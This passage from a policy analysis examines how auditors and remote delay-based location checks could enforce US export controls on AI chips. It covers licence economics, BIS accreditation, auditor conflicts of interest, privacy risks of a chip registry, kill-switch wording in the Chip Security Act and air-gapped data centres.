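The value of a licence therefore depends heavily on what BIS asks for. If BIS wanted auditors to detect most diversions within a month, a location firm could charge almost three times as much. It could charge even more for checks on small sites, which are expensive to inspect. The $27 figure is probably a little high because 2,000 small sites would need more than 200 follow-up visits.

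A tool that caught more smuggling would also be worth more, if somebody would pay for the extra catches. If smugglers divert 10,000 of the million chips each year and inspectors detect 95% of them, a perfect tool would find the 500 that inspectors miss. Assuming each find is worth $1,000 to the buyer, the tool could cost 50 cents more per chip. If half of all smugglers could fool inspectors with dummy servers, inspectors would find only about 4,800 of the diverted chips. The tool would find 5,200 more, which would add $5.20 per chip and raise the highest fee to $7.10.

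But the auditor might not value those finds, because it would be reporting its own client and could lose that client's business. The benefit would go to BIS and the public. An auditor would pay for better detection only if BIS required a certain detection rate or rewarded auditors for what they found.

The fee also has to cover the landmarks. At $1.90 per chip, a firm that spent $260,000 a year on 40 landmarks would need about 137,000 chips to break even, before staff costs. A $2.5 million network would need 1.3 million chips, and a $12.5 million network 6.6 million. This favours licensing over having every auditor build its own network. Five auditors with 300,000 chips each could together support the $2.5 million network, but one alone would pay only $570,000.

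Even so, a firm that licensed its tool for a million chips would earn at most $1.9 million a year. That might be a worthwhile addition to GeoComply's existing business, but it wouldn't pay for much new research at a start-up like Lucid.

Importers might be willing to pay far more than auditors would. An importer that had borrowed $280 million at 8% interest to buy 5,600 chips would save about $1.9 million in interest, or $333 per chip, if hiring an auditor let it skip a month's wait for an export licence. But the importer would still choose the cheapest auditor that BIS accepted, so competition would keep most of that money from auditors and their suppliers.

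BIS could require a remote check in every audit plan, so that auditors couldn't rely on inspectors alone. The cost of inspections would then no longer limit what location firms could charge auditors for a licence, but competition from Nvidia's free tool would, unless BIS also required an independent checker.

### What would BIS have to approve?

BIS would have to accredit each auditor and approve its plan. It would also have to decide whether to approve the location tool separately or let the auditor choose one.

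The bureau already relies on private testers in one part of its chip controls. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires an exporter seeking case-by-case review to have an independent laboratory confirm the chips' performance before they leave the United States. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States, have the necessary expertise and not be under Chinese control. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the sale except its testing fee.

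BIS doesn't accredit these laboratories in advance. The exporter chooses one and gives BIS its name and address, and BIS can disqualify it "at any time and for any reason". This system is quick to set up, but the laboratory's task is much easier than an export audit. The laboratory tests chips in its own building in the United States, before anyone could have smuggled them. An export auditor would have to monitor chips for years in a building that belongs to a possible smuggler.

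The headquarters rule in the laboratory criteria would exclude SGS, which is Swiss, Bureau Veritas, which is French, and possibly GeoComply, which started in Canada, from export auditing. The criteria's ban on financial stakes would disqualify Nvidia from auditing its own customers, even though IAPS's list of possible auditors includes manufacturers. BIS could drop the headquarters rule for auditors, since they need staff abroad anyway, but it has good reason to keep the ban on financial stakes.

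BIS could also find it harder to disqualify a location tool than a laboratory. When BIS disqualifies a laboratory, exporters who use it lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another. If every auditor licensed the same location tool, withdrawing its approval would stop all checks at once, so BIS might hesitate to act even if the tool were faulty. Having at least two approved tools would avoid this, but the market may be too small to support them.

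State gambling regulators provide a better model for approving the tool itself. They commonly license location services as suppliers to betting companies, and they rely on independent laboratories to test betting systems, including the location checks. A tester can carry a phone across a state line and see which bets go through.

BIS could organise a similar test for chips. Testers could place a chip in Manila, which is almost as far from Singapore as Shenzhen is, and try to make it appear to be in Singapore. If they made 300 independent attempts and none succeeded, BIS could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attempts would work. The attempts would need to use many different tricks, because repeating one failed trick 300 times would reveal little about the others. Testers would also have to run the tool on chips at known, truthfully reported addresses, to find out how often it wrongly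 rejected them.

Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald think BIS may eventually need to accredit the software that searches company records for hidden owners, and set minimum standards for its data and analysis. If BIS did the same for location tools, auditors could choose from an approved list, and BIS wouldn't have to reassess the same tool in every audit plan.

BIS also accepted delay checks in principle in its scheme for approved foreign data centres, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. That provision is probably no longer in force, because BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS had also approved only the general method, not any particular firm's version of it.

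Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three full-time employees could set up the scheme in two to five months, and that BIS would need 6 to 14 people to run it. A million chips would produce 840 inspection reports a year, or 60 for each of 14 employees, which seems manageable. Remote checks would produce far more reports, because thousands of chips might not respond in any one round while their servers were down. Auditors could resolve most of these cases before they reached BIS, which is a good reason to combine location tools with auditors.

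Judging by its record, BIS might struggle even with the smaller number. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found overdue checks that BIS managers hadn't known about. According to GAO, BIS also has no long-term workforce plan and last assessed staffing needs across the whole bureau in 2016. Before accrediting anyone, BIS would need a system that alerts supervisors to unread reports.

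### Would auditors report their own clients?

Importers would choose and pay the auditors who check them, so an auditor who reported a diversion could lose the client. A smuggler would also look for the least thorough auditor on BIS's list. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audit reform* describes the same conflict of interest in audits of working conditions and in financial accounting.

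Studies of other industries suggest the problem is real. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers to large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when they had audited the same factory before. In the export scheme, the importer is in the supplier's position because it pays for its own audit.

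Using a company's own staff as auditors may help. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways of sourcing auditors at a global clothing brand and found that in-house auditors recorded more violations. The equivalent for export controls would be BIS's own officers, but there are too few of them to do all the work.

Compulsory audits can also attract weak auditors. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* (Breuer, Le and Vetter, 2023) found that mandatory financial audits created demand mainly among smaller companies with little reason to buy an audit voluntarily, and that smaller audit firms with less experienced staff did the work. A small data centre in Malaysia that needed an audit only to receive its chips would probably choose a similar auditor.

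These studies cover factories and company accounts, where a violation can be a matter of judgement. It is easier to establish that a server is missing, so a second visit could expose a false report more reliably. But the money at stake is much greater. At $2.50 per chip, an auditor would earn $14,000 a year from a site with 5,600 chips, while 500 diverted chips would be worth $25 million. A smuggler could afford a $1 million bribe. If BIS had a 5% chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million for the auditor to lose money on average by taking the bribe. A small firm couldn't pay that much, so BIS might have to require insurance or a deposit.

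The IAPS proposal has some protection against lenient auditors, since BIS would accredit them, approve their plans and penalise any that didn't follow their plans. Those penalties would be more credible if BIS repeated some of the visits itself. Suppose auditors made 840 visits a year and falsified a tenth of their reports. If BIS repeated 42 of the visits at random, it would have about a 99% chance of choosing at least one with a false report. BIS would need to make each repeat visit soon after the auditor's, before a smuggler could claim to have moved the chips since.

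An experiment in India suggests that changing who pays the auditors would help too. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

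BIS could copy this arrangement by collecting a fee for each exported chip and using the money to pay auditors it assigns. Importers could no longer choose a lenient auditor, but auditors would have less reason to cut their prices. BIS could preserve some competition by asking auditors to bid for contracts that each cover a whole country.

Stricter liability, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre considers for factory audits, is another possible safeguard, but it could easily go too far in export auditing. If BIS penalised auditors for every diversion they missed, they would protect themselves by reporting every chip that stopped responding, and BIS would have to deal with reports of thousands of broken servers. It would be better to penalise auditors for ignoring evidence of diversion than for failing to find it.

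Auditors should also have to report any client that refuses an inspection. Huang told senators about Megaspeed's resistance to inspections roughly 18 months after Nvidia cut the company off, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). An audit plan could require the auditor to report a refusal to BIS within days.

Location tools could make auditors more honest, because the landmarks could send each result to BIS and the auditor at the same time. An auditor could still make excuses for a failed check but couldn't hide it. However, a location firm that depended on auditors for its income would have a similar conflict of interest. Auditors would prefer a tool that raised few alarms about their clients, and the firm could please them by setting generous limits on reply times. That is another reason for BIS to set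 the limits itself.

BIS could also buy the technology licence and give every auditor access to the results. At $1.90 per chip per year, covering a million chips would cost $1.9 million a year, or about 0.4% of the budget BIS has requested for 2027. The location firm's only customer would then be BIS, which would want it to find smuggled chips.

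## What does a location check reveal, and to whom?

The landmark's operator learns from a bare delay check which chip replied, when, and roughly how far away it was. One such record is fairly harmless, but millions of them, matched to a chip registry, would show where most newly exported AI chips are and who is using them. The main privacy risk therefore comes from the registry rather than the timing.

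### What a reply gives away

After a check, the landmark has the chip's signature, the time of day and the round-trip time. The exchange doesn't depend on what the chip is computing, so the record contains no information about the owner's data or models.

The landmark's operator also sees the internet address that the reply came from, which can reveal more than the timing because many addresses belong to a known company or data centre. The CAIS Action Fund defends location checks on the grounds that they place a chip only to within about 50 miles (80 km). That describes the result fairly, but the operator would know more unless it discarded the address.

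The operator can also learn more by combining the results of many checks. If 5,600 chips reply from one network, the operator can infer that somebody has spent about $280 million on a cluster there. If the number rises to 8,000, the operator learns of an expansion, perhaps before the company announces it. And if some of the chips start replying from a different network, their owner has probably moved or sold them.

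### What richer checks add

Some tools collect much more than location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence records power use and workload, and Lucid's testbed is meant to cover power, network traffic and which model is loaded.

Power use can reveal when a company is training a model, as the CAIS Action Fund acknowledges. Network traffic tends to grow as a data centre serves more users, so a competitor could use it to estimate how popular a service is. Anyone who has a copy of a model can compute its digital fingerprint and recognise a match, though the fingerprint doesn't reveal the model itself. Two sites with matching fingerprints are running the same model, even if the observer doesn't know which one.

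An officer who only wants to know whether a chip has left Malaysia doesn't need the extra data. It would be more relevant to the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Who would hold the data?

No rule settles this yet. The table shows what would probably happen under four arrangements.

| Who runs the check | Who sees the reply times | Who can name the customer | What BIS would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
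| Chip maker | Chip maker | Chip maker, from sales records | Reports of failures, and records for audits |
| Location firm hired by an exporter | Location firm | Exporter | Whatever the exporter reports |
| Auditor with a technology licence | Location firm and auditor | Auditor | Audit reports |
| BIS with a technology licence | Location firm and BIS | BIS, from the registry | Everything |

The chip maker's arrangement puts the most information in one company. Nvidia already knows many of its customers, and location checks would add to its records. Such records make a company an obvious target for spies. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that an independent investigation is continuing into an alleged foreign intelligence effort targeting Jensen Huang, though Nvidia's board was confident that his return as chief executive posed no national security risk.

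A location firm could work with less information, because testing a reply requires only the chip's public key and the country where the chip should be, not the owner's name. If the exporter kept the names, a thief would have to break into both companies to learn who owns a chip and where it is. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because the location firm could often guess the owner from the internet address.

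### The risks of a chip registry

If Commerce built the registry that the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act allows, smugglers could use a stolen copy to find owners with chips to sell, and hackers could use it to choose targets. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it which of America's allies were building large AI systems, and where.

Much of this is already public for the largest data centres, which need planning permission and a great deal of electricity. The registry would reveal the most about small sites and about customers who prefer not to disclose their purchases.

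Leaving out the users' names would reduce the harm but also make the registry less useful, because only the names would reveal a sale to a Chinese-owned neighbour. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because governments might later need it to verify a treaty on AI. That would make it more valuable, but more governments would then want to see it.

The June text applies the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which generally exempt licensing and enforcement information from public-records requests, so a competitor couldn't get the registry by filing one. Those rules don't protect the data from hackers, and the text doesn't limit how long Commerce could keep it.

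### Collecting and keeping less

The simplest safeguard would be for the landmark's operator to report only that a chip is outside China, or that the check couldn't establish this, and to keep the distance and internet address private. GeoComply's export service already reports a country or group of countries, so this would require little change.

Deleting old records is harder to reconcile with enforcement. When a chip passes a new check, its earlier passes become mostly redundant, which is a reason to delete passes after, say, 90 days and keep only failures. But if someone discovered after six months that smugglers had been defeating the tool, nobody could recheck the passes from the first three months. One compromise is to encrypt older records using threshold cryptography, with the key split among BIS, the auditor and the location firm so that any two of them could read the records together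 but none could alone.

The most private option is to disclose only the answer to an agreed question, such as "Are all the chips registered to this site outside China?" A program running in a trusted execution environment would check the records and output only yes or no. The owner and BIS could both use attestation to confirm that it was the program they had agreed on. If the answer was no, the owner would have to show BIS the records for that site so that BIS could see which chips had failed.

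The questions BIS can ask have to be limited. If it could ask whether a site had more than 5,000 chips, then whether the site had more than 7,500, and so on, 14 answers would be enough to find the exact number of chips at any site with up to 10,000.

### Would it amount to government surveillance?

The CAIS Action Fund replies to this objection that companies would hold the data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That matches the reporting duty in the original bill, but the June text would let Commerce collect the data for its own registry, so the reply is too reassuring about that version.

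A location check that only measures signal delay reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, and chip companies already collect more intrusive data from their customers. But letting Nvidia monitor temperatures to prevent breakdowns doesn't mean a customer has agreed to share anything with the American government.

The June text doesn't apply the requirements to chips in the United States, so the people with the most reason to object are abroad. The text also requires Commerce to propose how the rules would work in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders. A landmark in such a country could store the reply times there and send only a pass or fail result abroad.

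### A new way in for attackers

Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that any tracking system, such as GPS parts or beacons inside chips, would immediately become a security weakness and could broadcast the locations of sensitive sites. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also reports critics' concern that attackers could exploit a chip that "calls home".

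The CAIS Action Fund answers that a delay check needs only a software update and can use the attestation features already in the chips. That removes the worry about new hardware but not the one about software, because any program that accepts outside messages may have a bug, and the chip owner has to let those messages through the firewall.

Good design can make the opening very small. The server could start each connection itself, so that the firewall never had to accept incoming connections, and the landmark would send its challenge over the connection the server had opened. The program would need to accept only a random number of fixed length, which would give an attacker few ways to exploit it.

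An attacker could also flood a landmark with traffic, making thousands of correctly located chips fail their checks at once. This would be a nuisance if a failed check led to a phone call, but if it disabled the chip, the attacker could shut down other people's data centres.

### Does the bill ban kill switches?

A delay check can't turn a chip off, but the fear that such checks might lead to a shutoff mechanism has some basis. The IAPS outline for a location system suggested that chips could slow down or stop after failed checks.

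The June text of the Act from the U.S. Congress doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, but doesn't forbid it to require one either. It reads: "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) This is weaker than the CAIS Action Fund's claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

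The difference matters because the text elsewhere preserves all of Commerce's other export control powers and tells Commerce to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A remote shutdown would be one such way. Congress could settle the question by writing that Commerce "may not require" a kill switch. The wording in the December defence bill could differ.

### China's complaint about the H20

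In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on selling the H20 to China only weeks earlier, CSIS notes. The regulator cited American AI experts, who it said had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down, according to a news report quoted by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

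The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's public position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia also distinguishes hardware backdoors from software features that the user controls. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes enforcement harder because a smuggler can switch off such a feature. A rule can get around this by letting owners keep the switch but requiring them to explain why a chip isn't reporting its location.

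The Chinese allegation came with little detail, and a remote shutdown would be hard to carry out. A GPU has no internet connection of its own, so the command would have to pass through a server and a firewall that the operator controls. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, pointed out that a chip could instead be designed to stop working unless it regularly received encrypted "stay alive" messages. This would work even on a smuggled chip in a sealed building. But any buyer who unplugged the network would notice it, and it would disable honest customers' chips whenever their connection failed for long enough.

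### Have buyers gone elsewhere?

CSIS warns that embedded controls could push customers towards chip makers in Europe or Israel that seem more neutral. It names no buyer that has switched for this reason. Its closest example is the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concern that the US could control the aircraft through its software. But rising costs and a wish for strategic independence also played a part, and countries have more alternatives when buying fighters than when buying the most advanced AI chips.

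Chinese purchases wouldn't be clear evidence either. Beijing was already using earlier export controls to justify investment in domestic chip makers such as Biren and Moore Threads, so a Chinese company that stops buying from Nvidia may have been under pressure to stop anyway. Better evidence would come from Southeast Asia, where Nvidia has begun to require its software. One reseller was willing to adopt it in return for chips, which suggests that such buyers care more about supply than privacy, at least while Nvidia's chips are scarce.

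### Is this another Clipper Chip?

The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with the National Security Agency's backing. It would have encrypted private communications but given the government access to the keys, so that investigators could read the messages. The encryption method was secret. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. The government abandoned the scheme after a public backlash.

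The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip for good reasons. The Clipper Chip gave access to the content of messages, while a delay check reveals a reply time. The Clipper Chip also needed new hardware, and anyone could inspect a delay check's software if its makers published it. The CAIS Action Fund also argues that companies would control the whole process, but this argument is weaker because it depends on how Commerce uses its powers.

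CSIS instead draws a commercial parallel. It says European and Asian firms marketed rival products as more private, and American companies lost business and reputation. CSIS gives no figures for the losses, but this is a fair warning that foreign customers may react badly to a government requirement, even a harmless one. The comparison would fit better if Commerce required reports on workloads or models as well as location.

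### Gaps in the law

The legal objection to the original bill is that it required location checks without setting a security standard, a penalty or a budget. It mentioned confidentiality only in connection with later, improved mechanisms. It also left the method open, so a seller might have chosen something as easy to fake as GPS. One remedy would be to make delay checks the default and require a seller to justify any other method in writing. Congress set a precedent for minimum standards in 2020 by requiring the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write security requirements for internet-connected devices that federal agencies use.

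The June text fixes part of this. It treats any violation as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which carries criminal penalties for wilful offences. It also requires Commerce to consult privacy and security experts and to ask the public how companies should share information securely. But its instruction to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity covers only the improved mechanisms, which might not arrive until 2030. The text sets no minimum standard for protecting the registry and provides no new funding for the extra work it gives BIS.

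### Data centres with no internet connection

Some data centres are air-gapped, or kept off outside networks for security, and others connect only occasionally. A landmark on the internet can't time replies from a chip in an air-gapped building, and trade associations have used this to argue that companies couldn't comply with the Chip Security Act. CSIS adds that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so even a connected site will have some chips that don't reply.

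The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill accepts on-site audits and company attestations instead. At Grunewald's price, even monthly visits to a site with 5,600 chips would cost about $6.40 per chip a year. An inspector could challenge the chips with a portable device, without connecting anything to the internet.

These substitutes suit some owners much better than others. An American cloud company that runs an air-gapped site abroad could probably use an attestation. A foreign defence ministry couldn't, because no American company would control its chips. The ministry would have to admit inspectors, and it is the kind of customer least likely to want them. Commerce might accept an auditor from the ministry's own country under the bill's provision for other methods.

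Another option could be a trusted module inside the building, like the one Bill Foster has described. It could send out its signed results through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, so the connection wouldn't open the site to outside attackers. Somebody would still have to visit occasionally to confirm that the module and the chips hadn't moved together.

Whatever the substitute, owners should have to declare an air-gapped site before the chips arrive. Otherwise a smuggler whose chips had stopped responding to location checks could claim that the data centre had just gone offline for security.
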